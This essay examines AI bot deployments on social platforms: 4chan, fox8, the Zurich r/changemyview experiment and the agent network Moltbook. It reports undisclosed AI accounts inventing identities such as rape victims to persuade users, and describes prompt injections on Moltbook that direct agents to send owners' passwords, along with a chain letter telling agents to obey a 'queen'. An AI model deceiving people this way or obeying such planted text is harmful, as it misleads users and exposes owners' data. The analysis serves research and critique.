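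The account's most popular post was a harmless story about people living in elevator shafts. But it also replied when someone asked formerly suicidal people for advice, crediting its parents, teachers and friends with keeping it alive. That comment had 157 upvotes and some heartfelt replies when The Next Web wrote about it.

Users of 4chan also became suspicious of Yannic Kilcher's bots in 2022 because they posted so much. Kilcher had fine-tuned GPT-J, an openly available LLM, on 134.5 million posts from the site's "politically incorrect" board (Mellor 2022, *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*). The bots made over 30,000 posts in a few days (The Gradient 2022), which Kilcher estimated was 10% of all posts on the board (repeated by Brookings). Users noticed one poster, apparently from the Seychelles, in thread after thread. Some correctly guessed that it was a bot, while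 others suspected a police operation.

AI researchers objected strongly to the deployment. Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning it, and hundreds of people signed. Hugging Face, where Kilcher had published the model, restricted and then disabled access to it, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,400 times. Kilcher called the project a prank and asked critics for one concrete instance of harm. One critic, Jonathan Mannhart, compared this to a polluter asking to see a case of lung cancer that his own smoke had caused. The comparison is fair because nobody was measuring harm on the board, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that the model was harmless.

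The Gradient reports that the project began as a plan for a paper that would use the bots as a sort of Turing test, to see whether people could tell them from humans. It would have been a poor test because users were reacting to how often the bots posted as well as to what they wrote.

### fox8: found through its refusals

An account's posts can reveal that an AI wrote them even if the account posts at a normal pace. In 2023 ChatGPT often refused requests with a stock sentence containing the words "as an AI language model", and a program that posted ChatGPT's output unfiltered would publish those refusals too. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for that phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts.

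Yang and Menczer checked 100 of these accounts by hand and judged that 76 belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. The researchers identified every account that linked to any of the three, 1,140 in all, and named the network fox8.

The accounts posed as people interested in cryptocurrency and used selfies stolen from other sites. They followed, retweeted and replied to each other, and also replied to accounts outside the network. About 3% of their tweets linked to the three websites, which took their articles from outlets such as Forbes and urged visitors to install suspicious software.

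Of the leaked refusals, 81% were responses to requests for harmful or hateful content. Such requests may still have been a minority of all the operator's requests, because a request for a cheerful tweet would rarely have been refused.

Leaked refusals can expose only careless operators. The fox8 accounts averaged about 150 tweets each and leaked 1,205 refusals, around 1% of their output. A filter that blocked a single phrase would have hidden nearly all of these refusals. The search probably missed part of fox8 too. Yang and Menczer compared the network with the 7,972 other accounts that had posted the phrase, so all 1,140 accounts in the network must have posted it. The study therefore leaves out any fox8 account that never leaked a refusal.

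The detection tools of the time were little help. Botometer, which analyzes accounts' profiles, posts and connections, rated almost all of the bots as human. GPTZero, which analyzes text, gave scores near zero even to the leaked refusals. OpenAI's detector did better, with an F1 score of 0.84 on a sample that was half bots and half people. But when Yang and Menczer applied the same threshold to 1,986 random accounts, it flagged 815. They inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. The detector had given high scores to tweets as short as "thank you" and "amen".

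### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted at a modest pace, and a member of the team read every comment before it went up. Posters on the subreddit award a "delta" to replies that shift their view, and the researchers used deltas to measure persuasion.

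The researchers started with 34 accounts, but Reddit shadow-banned 21 within two weeks, hiding their posts from other users, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). Reddit's defences, which would later also stop o1 in the AI Village, missed the 13 accounts that posted most of the comments. Those accounts made 10 to 15 posts a day, presumably in total, since 13 accounts each posting that often would have written over 15,000 comments.

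Sources give different totals for the comments. The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers comments on 1,061 posts, but the team wrote it while the experiment was still running. The moderators counted about 1,700 comments, and The Decoder gives 1,783. The archive the moderators later released contains 1,532.

Suppose someone posts that physics teachers should earn more than English teachers. The draft describes what happened next:

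1. An LLM checked that a reply would need no knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The program assigned the post at random to one of three conditions, called Generic, Personalization and Community Aligned.
3. In the Personalization condition only, another LLM read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. The program generated 16 replies. For Generic and Personalization, it used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For Community Aligned, it used a GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.
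5. An LLM judge compared the replies in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
6. An account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

### Invented lives

Many of the replies included invented personal histories. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. One described being sexually abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. The researchers said they had reviewed every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful, so they evidently did not consider an invented history of sexual abuse harmful.

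In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used an LLM to label all 1,532 released comments. By those labels, 42.9% of the comments claimed some identity or experience in the first person, and only 3.9% relied on formal credentials. The accounts disagreed with the poster in 93.3% of comments, usually while conceding something, and cited outside sources in 74.8%. Jaidka and Ahmed think the accounts did this far more than people do on the same forum, but their figures for people come from other studies, not from the same threads.

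The related finding that 46.1% of comments "targeted" an identity is weaker. One example is a comment that mentions teenagers while discussing teenagers' mental health, which is very different from using what a profiler has learned about the poster. The archive doesn't record which comments came from the Personalization condition, so outsiders can't check how the accounts used those profiles.

### Were the accounts six times as persuasive as people?

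The draft reports that the accounts won deltas three to six times as often as people did:

| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community Aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. The comparison even favoured people in some ways, since a human comment counted as successful if anyone won a delta anywhere in the replies beneath it. The draft also reports that the Personalization condition outperformed 98% of experienced users who had already earned at least 30 deltas, so careless human comments can't explain the whole difference.

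Another problem with the comparison is that the team discarded 583 of its 1,061 posts because they had been deleted. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete, the remaining posts would make the accounts look more persuasive than they were. But with conditions of roughly equal size, the percentages in the table imply about 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced one, the overall rate would be 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate.

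Speed probably helped too, since the delays centred on about 15 minutes and the accounts often replied before most other commenters. The draft reports that its results held after allowing for speed, but gives no figures. It also doesn't state whether the human comments came from the same filtered set of posts.

The most serious problem is that the accounts could lie. Some people lie on Reddit too, but an honest person arguing about foreign hospitals can cite their own bad treatment only if it happened, whereas the model could invent a relevant experience for any post. The experiment had no condition in which the model had to argue without a false identity, so it can't separate the quality of the arguments from the effect of the invented experience. If researchers can match the archive to the deltas, they could at least compare comments with and without claims of personal experience.

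A delta is also limited evidence of persuasion. The rules let posters give one for a change to part of their view, and nobody checked a month later whether the change had lasted. The draft nonetheless describes the results as approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the effect of a single reply on a forum whose members had asked for counterarguments.

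The experiment gives no good evidence that profiling worked. Personalization scored 1.2 percentage points higher than Generic, but with about 160 posts in each condition, it could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points worse to 10 points better. The low score for Community Aligned is hard to interpret because that condition changed both the training and the mix of models. The moderators raised a similar objection about the number of models involved.

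According to the draft, users never voiced a suspicion that an AI had written the comments. Some may have suspected it but kept quiet because of the subreddit's rules, so their silence is weaker evidence of a successful disguise than it seems. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to reassure members that discussing the fake accounts would not break Rule 3.

### The complaint and the end of the paper

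The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and, on 26 April, informed the subreddit. Their rules ban undisclosed AI content, and they wrote that they would have refused permission. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their ethics application to personalised ones without asking the ethics commission again. Their demands included a public apology, a review of the approval process and a promise that future researchers would get moderators' permission. They also wanted the university to prevent publication, so that other researchers would have less reason to do the same.

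The researchers replied that "an unaware setting was necessary". They argued that people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently, and that real manipulators won't ask for consent. They described their accounts' output as negligible compared with the subreddit's 7,000 posts a day. They also claimed that the ethics committee had approved the approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical.

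The university's account is less favourable to the researchers. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the study exceptionally challenging in April 2024 and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. They plainly did not follow the last recommendation, but the committee's opinions are not binding, so it could not stop the experiment. Swissinfo reports that this was the only one of four proposed studies to involve AI bots.

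The university at first defended publication. It formally warned the principal investigator but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Then Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. By 29 April the researchers had decided not to publish. They apologised and permanently stopped using the dataset, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The university promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities before future experiments.

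The draft of the withdrawn paper is still in circulation because Retraction Watch kept a copy. People can quote its figure of six times the human rate even though no one can check the analysis behind it.

Critics disagreed with the university about the risks. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Losing that trust would affect the whole forum, including people who never encountered one of the accounts, and a count of deltas can't measure that harm. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who had joined because the subreddit seemed a "safe human place", told The Washington Post that he felt violated.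 He also thought the researchers were well-meaning and right about the dangers of AI.

### A forecast of AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* that one operator will be able to run thousands of AI personas, a larger threat than fox8 or the Zurich accounts. They expect these personas to coordinate, join communities, test different messages and keep the ones that work. The main danger they describe is a false consensus, in which people adopt a view because many seemingly independent strangers hold it. They propose constant monitoring for coordinated accounts, optional warnings in users' browsers, persuasion tests before companies release models and an observatory backed by the United Nations.

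This is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite evidence that earlier campaigns achieved little. The 2016 Twitter operation by Russia's Internet Research Agency had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content. The researchers argue that such campaigns were limited by human labour, blunt messages and slow revision, and that LLMs remove these limits. But better writing doesn't guarantee an audience. The fox8 accounts averaged 74 followers, some of which were other fox8 accounts.

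The Zurich experiment did not test false consensus either. Its 1,532 archived comments were spread across 1,515 threads, so two of its accounts rarely appeared in the same discussion. Evidence for a swarm would be a group of accounts, run by one operator, that joined the same conversations and changed tactics based on the results.

### What researchers can learn with consent

Researchers need undisclosed accounts to measure whether people notice an AI among them and how they respond to one they haven't noticed. A label can also change who sees a message or replies to it. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a labelled AI account that posted fact-checks under YouTube videos. YouTube removed many of its first comments, perhaps because they contained links or were labelled as coming from a bot. One user replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and did not engage further.

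A label may matter less once people read a message. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) cites work by Gallegos and colleagues, who found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasive effects. If that also holds on forums, the Zurich team could have labelled its accounts as AI and still studied how persuasive their arguments were. It would have needed secrecy only to test whether people could spot the accounts.

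Researchers could study even that question without deceiving people who never agreed to it. Volunteers could join a forum knowing that some accounts are AI, but not which ones. They would be more suspicious than ordinary users, so the accounts would probably seem easier to detect than they are. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's story suggested asking the subreddit in advance whether it would accept deceptive research of this general kind. The reader expected it to refuse, but argued that this was no reason not to ask.

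Studies whose participants consented have since covered much of what the Zurich team wanted to know about persuasion. Argyle and colleagues (2025) used LLMs as trained confederates, who follow a researcher's script in a psychology experiment. Their two online survey experiments tested whether tailored messages or interactive chats worked better than a single generic argument, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026). This resembles the Zurich team's comparison of its Personalization and Generic conditions, but did not involve secretly profiling strangers.

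Two larger studies in *Science* and *Nature* found that chatbots could change people's views on candidates and policies. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the chatbots did this by supplying large amounts of information, some of it fabricated, rather than by tailoring their arguments. That fits the tiny difference between the two Zurich conditions and the number of outside sources that Jaidka and Ahmed found in the comments.

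With consent, researchers can also question people again later to see whether a change of view lasted, which a delta doesn't show. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. *Science* has since flagged that paper because of problems with its data and screening, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The three researchers' reanalysis gave similar results. The problems were found through a public dataset, whereas nobody outside the Zurich team can rerun its analysis.

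Other methods avoid live users. OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview, which the subreddit's moderators cited as a more ethical approach. An archive can't show how the original poster would have answered a new reply, so someone else has to judge how persuasive the reply is.

Researchers can also fill a simulated network with bots, and Schroeder and colleagues recommend this for testing detectors before elections. But Ng, Carley and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?* that simulated LLM bots differed from both people and real bots in their language and connections, so a detector that catches every simulated swarm could miss a real one.

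## Moltbook in 2026: the earlier findings tested

Thousands of people set up Moltbook's agents separately and for their own reasons, which no simulated network can reproduce. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social Simulacra in the Wild* that researchers running a simulation choose the model, the prompts and who talks to whom. On Moltbook nobody controlled all of these. The site is therefore useful for checking what Chirper, Truth Terminal and the AI Village seemed to show, but the lack of control makes it hard to find out why anything happened there.

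### How agents joined

An owner usually told an assistant already running on OpenClaw or similar software to read a file on Moltbook's site. The file explained how to register, and the owner could then claim the agent with a post on X. From then on, the agent visited on a timer, read some posts and decided whether to write, vote or follow another agent. Matt Schlicht had copied the layout from Reddit, with threaded comments, a karma score and topical forums called "submolts".

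According to Li, Moltbook's file also suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, ask for advice on a tricky problem or start a discussion about life as an agent.

*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that the agents also worked as personal assistants or coding tools, and compares them to programmers who answer questions on Stack Overflow alongside their jobs. The comparison is a little generous to the agents, because their owners' settings determined when they visited.

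On Chirper, one company ran every account through the same posting cycle, and the people who wrote the characters could mostly just watch. A Moltbook owner chose the agent's model, schedule and character, and could tell it what to post at any moment. The agent often ran on the owner's computer, with access to files and passwords, whereas a Chirper character could take only the actions the site offered.

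Researchers therefore knew much less about each account than they had on Chirper, and they disagree even about whether the agents have memory. A table in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists Moltbook's agents as having memory and Chirper's as having none. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Attraction, Not Adaptation* that Moltbook's agents don't appear to have any autobiographical memory. Neither description fits the software, since Chirper kept a database of each account's past posts and OpenClaw stores memories in files.

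### The site after January

On 31 January, 404 Media reported that anyone could take over any agent through an unsecured database. Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's key. In February it added a puzzle meant to keep people out. On 10 March Meta bought the site for an undisclosed sum and brought the team into its Superintelligence Labs.

Moltbook has stayed open, but its early level of activity didn't last. For *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) collected 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments up to 31 July. Activity peaked in the second week. The number of comments later became fairly steady, while the number of posts kept falling. Tens of thousands of accounts lasted less than two weeks, and only hundreds lasted three months or more.

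Posting fell sharply after early May, by a rough calculation. The archive that Li, Han and colleagues used has 3.11 million posts up to 6 May, or about 31,000 a day. Di Ciocco and colleagues' total is 147,000 higher, which would mean about 1,700 a day from May to July. The second figure could be well off because these are separate collections, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it.

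In June, Moltbook claimed 2.9 million registered agents and listed 206,839 of them as human-verified. By the end of July, only 183,565 accounts had ever posted or commented.

Reports later in the year described message boards shared by one AI laboratory's own agents, so Moltbook was not the only place where agents wrote to each other.

### Who was really posting?

Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents at the end of January. The security company Wiz got into the site's database, and its report *Hacking Moltbook* found only about 17,000 human owners behind those agents, an average of 88 each. Nothing limited how fast someone could register agents, so a short script could have created millions. Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz's Gal Nagli, who concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

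The 88-to-1 ratio counts all registered agents, though, and most of them never posted. Li counted 55,932 authors in the first two weeks. If they all belonged to those 17,000 owners, each owner had about three active agents on average. Some people surely ran hundreds, but the average doesn't show how many did.

People could also post without using an agent. An agent posts by sending the site a short web request that includes its key, and a person can send the same request by hand. Wiz demonstrated this, and the Wired journalist Reece Rogers got onto the site by copying the commands meant for agents.

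The puzzle that Moltbook added in February is a maths problem about lobsters, written in garbled text, with a time limit too short for most people. Anyone can pass it by having a model solve it. It also doesn't stop an owner from telling a real agent exactly what to post.

Li tried to detect that kind of steering from the timing of posts, treating irregular posting as a sign of human influence. Li had no accounts whose true status was known, so the main check was the outage. Every agent's key had stopped working, and owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that the accounts under human influence came back first.

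But Li also reports that 47.9% of the accounts active from 3 to 6 February looked autonomous, up from 9.2% before the outage. Li's explanation is that timer-driven agents didn't need reconnecting and came back before the people did, which contradicts the earlier explanation.

The outage may have produced both results. Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown, but according to the times in the paper, it lasted nearly 68 hours, from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for three days before the outage and seven days after it. It has 60 gaps of four hours and one of 68. The average gap is 5.0 hours and the standard deviation is 8.1, so the agent scores 1.6, well inside the range that Li reads as human. Unless the calculation excludes the outage, busy agents that returned after it would look irregular even if they posted on a fixed schedule. Agents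 that joined in February would have no such gap, and neither would accounts scored only on their posts from 3 to 6 February.

*Autoreflection* (2026) objects more generally that irregular posting doesn't show that a person is posting, although perfectly regular posting around the clock for a week does show automation. An agent may run off schedule because somebody mentioned it, because the site refused a request and the program retried, or because the owner closed a laptop or ran out of credit.

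Even regular posting shows only that a program submitted the posts. Four accounts with names such as EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, and Li concludes that one person ran all four. They wrote 32% of the comments Li had collected by then, but only about 3% of the 3.86 million the site recorded over the fortnight. Although nobody typed those comments, calling the accounts autonomous would be misleading, because somebody was evidently using them to flood the site.

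*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found another account that made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. The paper treats this as a sign of heavy automation but does not assume that every account was non-human. That caution seems right for all the Moltbook data, because although most of the volume must have come from programs, the share that people steered is unknown.

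### Who wrote the most

Goyal and colleagues compared five submolts with the subreddits of the same name from 27 January to 9 February. The subjects were consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and "offmychest", where people share their troubles. The data include 9,530 Moltbook posts and 10,680 Reddit posts. The larger totals described as posts in the abstract, 73,899 for Moltbook and 189,838 for Reddit, are mostly comments.

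Activity was much more unequal on Moltbook than on Reddit, with a Gini coefficient of 0.84 compared with 0.47. The Gini coefficient is the average difference in number of posts between two accounts picked at random (possibly the same account twice), divided by twice the average number of posts per account. It is 0 if everyone posts equally and close to 1 if one account among many writes everything.

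If nine of ten accounts post once and the tenth posts 12 times, the average is 2.1 posts. Two random picks, with repeats allowed, pair the tenth account with one of the others 18% of the time. Those two accounts differ by 11 posts, so the average difference is 0.18 × 11 = 1.98. Dividing that by twice the average, 4.2, gives a coefficient of 0.47, as on Reddit. If the tenth account posts 141 times, the average rises to 15 and the coefficient is 0.18 × 140 ÷ 30 = 0.84, as on Moltbook. The real averages were close to these, at 2.3 texts per author on Reddit and 14.8 on Moltbook.

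The top 1% of Moltbook's authors wrote 47.7% of the text, compared with 13.5% on Reddit. Some of this inequality must come from owners' settings, since an agent that runs every few minutes can write far more than one that runs every four hours. Small human forums can also be very unequal. The consciousness subreddit had an inequality score of 0.70, not far below the 0.77 to 0.82 of individual submolts.

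Goyal and colleagues also found that 33.8% of the agents wrote in at least two of the five submolts, while 0.5% of Reddit's authors wrote in two of the five subreddits. The five subreddits are a tiny part of Reddit, whereas the five submolts were a larger part of early Moltbook. When the researchers limited the Reddit sample to as many authors as there were agents, the Reddit figure among the most active rose to 2.4%, still far below the agents' figure.

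Di Ciocco and colleagues compared Moltbook with Reddit in 2008, when Reddit had fewer than 2,000 forums, and found that agents kept their comments to fewer communities than people did. This seems to contradict the previous result, but both can be true because the previous result counts any visit, while this one measures where most of the comments go. For example, an agent with 95 comments in the catch-all submolt "general", three in philosophy and two in consciousness has highly concentrated comments but still counts as a shared author.

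The submolts looked alike because the same accounts wrote in many of them. A program that guessed a text's community from its wording was right 60.3% of the time on Moltbook and 74.1% on Reddit. When Goyal and colleagues kept only authors who wrote in a single community, the program's accuracy rose to 80.2% on Moltbook, above Reddit's 73.5%. This suggests that LLM accounts don't inevitably make every forum sound the same.

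Writing on Moltbook was also less personal than on Reddit. "I" and related words were 72% rarer in posts, and words for negative emotion were 64% rarer. LLM accounts don't always write this way, since Chirper's accounts had shared more personal details than people do. Many of Chirper's characters were instructed to be people with a job and a home town, while Moltbook's agents often wrote as assistants.

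Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished Moltbook text from Reddit text with 95.2% accuracy, much better than the untrained methods that had done poorly on Chirper. They warn that it has learned to separate the two sites, which is easier than finding an LLM account hidden among people.

### Few replies and little sign of influence

Three quarters of the accounts in Di Ciocco and colleagues' data posted at least once but never commented. The other quarter wrote all the comments, about 390 each on average. In a common pattern, one agent commented on two others and neither responded.

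Li found that when one agent had commented on another's post, the second had also commented on a post by the first in only 1.09% of cases. Li puts the usual figure in human networks at 20 to 30%. The measure misses replies that an author makes under its own post, but these can't have been common, since 93.8% of comments answered a post directly rather than another comment. On Chirper, accounts had returned 42.8% of follows. Following takes much less effort than commenting, but the gap is still large.

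*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examines whether such activity is social or only imitates social behavior. According to the paper, short paths and tight clusters are not evidence either way, because a network can acquire both from sparse links and a few long-range ones. The same caution applies to Chirper's small-world structure. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions. But Li, Li and Zhou found no lasting leaders, because the most influential agents changed from day to day.

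Li, Li and Zhou also tested whether agents influenced each other. Suppose Marta, the invented lighthouse keeper, comments on a post about bees. If the bee post influenced Marta, Marta's later posts should be closer to it in meaning than the earlier ones. The researchers compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before such a comment with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer, and the results were much the same when the researchers replaced the post the agent had commented on with a random one from the same day.

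A second test checked whether votes influenced what agents posted. The researchers took ten of an agent's posts, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the high-scoring ones. They moved no more than they would have if the scores had been shuffled. The researchers call this "interaction without influence".

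This conflicts with the finding from Chirper, where connected accounts appeared to grow more alike over a year. The conflict may partly be because the Chirper result was weaker than it looked, since it lacked a comparison with unconnected accounts. Time could also matter, since the paper by Li, Li and Zhou is dated three weeks after Moltbook opened, while the stricter Chirper study found no reliable influence before week 33.

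The feeds also differed. Chirper kept showing each account posts from the accounts it followed. On Moltbook, Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between two agents came through a new post with fewer than ten upvotes, and few pairs seem to have met regularly. A single comment on a stranger's post involves little exposure to another agent. In the AI Village, where a few agents read the same chat every day and saved notes on it, a false claim spread quickly through the group. The Moltbook result is therefore good evidence that a passing encounter does not change an agent's later posts, but weaker evidence about agents that work together.

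Li, Han and colleagues followed 42 submolts for 100 days and reached a similar view. Posts became significantly more alike over time in 12 submolts and significantly less alike in eight. Newcomers already sounded like the submolt they joined, and those that fitted in stayed active longer. Agents that stayed for a long time didn't change their language, so in the terms used for Chirper, this is homophily without social influence.

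The evidence about newcomers is the weakest part of the study. The researchers checked whether an agent's first post was closer to the average of the submolt it had joined than to that of another submolt picked at random. A first post in a philosophy forum will usually be about philosophy, so a positive result was almost certain. An agent may also read several of a forum's posts just before writing. A model can imitate a community's style from a single prompt, whereas a person needs weeks to pick it up, and this test can't distinguish an agent that has just done so from one that already fitted in.

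Li, Han and colleagues also report that the submolts' vocabularies drifted apart. The average divergence between two submolts rose from 0.39 in week 5 to 0.52 in week 22. If those submolts got quieter along with the rest of the site, some of that rise is an artefact, because small samples of words differ more by chance than large ones. Di Ciocco and colleagues compared the average meaning of post titles in a wider set of submolts and found that the submolts became more alike towards the end of July. Submolts' content also matched their names less and less, which didn't happen on early Reddit.

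Hostility doesn't seem to have spread much either. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) found that negative posts drew many more replies than others, but that most of the replies were neutral. On Chirper, abusive posts had attracted a higher share of abusive comments. But negative posts aren't always abusive, so the two sites may differ less than these results suggest.

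### Religion and revolt

The posts that made Moltbook famous were about conscious machines, secret languages, the end of humanity and a lobster religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". The religion's founding post, on 29 January, announced that the Church of Molt was open and that 63 prophet seats remained.

Apart from those about consciousness, such posts were a small part of the site. Before the outage, Crustafarianism accounted for 0.51% of posts and hostility to humans for 0.43%. People saw so many of them because others shared screenshots. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist.

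Li looked for the first post on each of six themes, scored the posting rhythm of the account that published it, and measured how much the theme declined after the outage.

| Theme | Rhythm of the first account | Decline after the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | To about a seventh |
| "My human" | Not classified | To about a quarter |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | To about a third |
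| Consciousness | Irregular | To about two fifths |
| Promotion of cryptocurrency | Irregular | To about two fifths |
| Secret languages | Not classified | To about two thirds |

Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven" and notes that none of the six began with a clearly autonomous account. But only 15.3% of accounts were classified as autonomous, so four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about 51% of the time (0.847⁴). The finding would therefore be unsurprising even if people had no special role in these themes.

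The declines are inconclusive. "My human" fell further than Crustafarianism, and Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's list of suggested subjects, not to people writing posts. Jokes also lose their appeal over time, and the accounts that returned after the outage were a different mix, with more promotion and technical talk and much less casual chat.

Li also argues that the Church of Molt is too deliberately absurd for an AI to have invented. The Goatse religion is a good counterexample, since two copies of Claude made it up in a conversation that Andy Ayrey had left running. A model posting on a site full of lobster jokes could easily invent a lobster church, but so could its owner, and the public record doesn't show which happened.

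A chain letter on the site gives better evidence about how ideas spread. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes a post that asked every agent to write in a submolt called m/askmoltys and to copy the whole invitation into all its future posts. It ended by ordering agents never to ignore their "queen". The paper attributes most of the traffic to seven accounts that posted nearly in sync and were probably controlled by one person. Some other agents obeyed, but they don't seem to have passed the idea on, and they stopped when the seven accounts did.

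This fits what happened on Chirper, where accounts readily copied from what they saw, but few ever used #KillAllHumans. An agent may follow a strange instruction it has just read without passing it on. A movement would need each convert to recruit at least one more, and the chain letter didn't spread at that rate even though it included an explicit request to pass it on.

Counts of alarming posts on Moltbook need to be read as carefully as those on Chirper. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a study by Jiang and colleagues that classed 27% of 44,000 posts as harmful, with the highest rates in discussions of governance. That is about sixty times the share of posts that Li classed as hostile to humans, so most of the harmful posts must have been something other than calls for revolt. Neither figure shows whether any agent acted on what it wrote.

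### Tokens, scams and leaked keys

A token called MOLT launched alongside the site and rose by more than 1,800% within 24 hours. The rise sped up after Marc Andreessen followed Moltbook's account on X, much as his attention had helped GOAT. The rise may not have taken much money, as with the small tokens that Truth Terminal endorsed.

Li found that promotional content rose from 20.1% of posts before the outage to 28.0% just after it, and suggests that people with something to sell were quickest to reconnect their agents. In Li, Han and colleagues' study, posts converged fastest in the submolt "usdc", which shares its name with a crypto token pegged to the dollar. They treat convergence as a sign that a community is finding its own voice, but accounts repeating the same advertisement would also make posts converge.

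Some posts targeted the agents with prompt injections, which are pieces of text that a model may mistake for instructions. For example, someone might post instructions for any agent that reads them to send its owner's passwords to a certain address. Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory analysis that found prompt injections in 2.6% of Moltbook's content.

A prompt injection could at worst have made a Chirper character write a silly post, but it could expose an OpenClaw owner's email and files if the agent had access to them. Security staff at 1Password and Cisco also criticised OpenClaw's "skills", add-on instructions that owners download, because little stopped a malicious skill from running programs on the owner's computer or copying files from it. At least one person published a working demonstration.

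The largest known exposure was more ordinary and came from Moltbook's own database. Schlicht had said publicly that he had not written a line of the site's code and had left that to an AI. Wiz's researchers found a database key in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Publishing such a key is normally safe, because the database has rules about what each visitor may see. Moltbook had not switched those rules on, so the key opened everything:

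- the login tokens of all 1.5 million agents, with which anyone could post as any of them
- more than 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained passwords to other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text

The private messages show how an owner's credentials can leak through an agent without any attack on the owner's computer. An agent had sent a key to another agent in a message that seemed private, and a fault on a third party's site then exposed the key.

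Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last fix was in place at 01:00 the next day. After two rounds of repairs, the researchers found they could still edit any post on the site, and they changed one to prove it. This was arguably worse than the leak, because someone could have put a prompt injection into a popular post under a trusted agent's name, and thousands of agents would have read it on their next visit.

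Wiz reports no sign that anyone did this and no theft from owners, but it warns that the exposure casts doubt on the posts, votes and karma scores from that period. The church, the manifestos and the secret languages first appeared then, so Moltbook's most famous posts date from when its records were least reliable.
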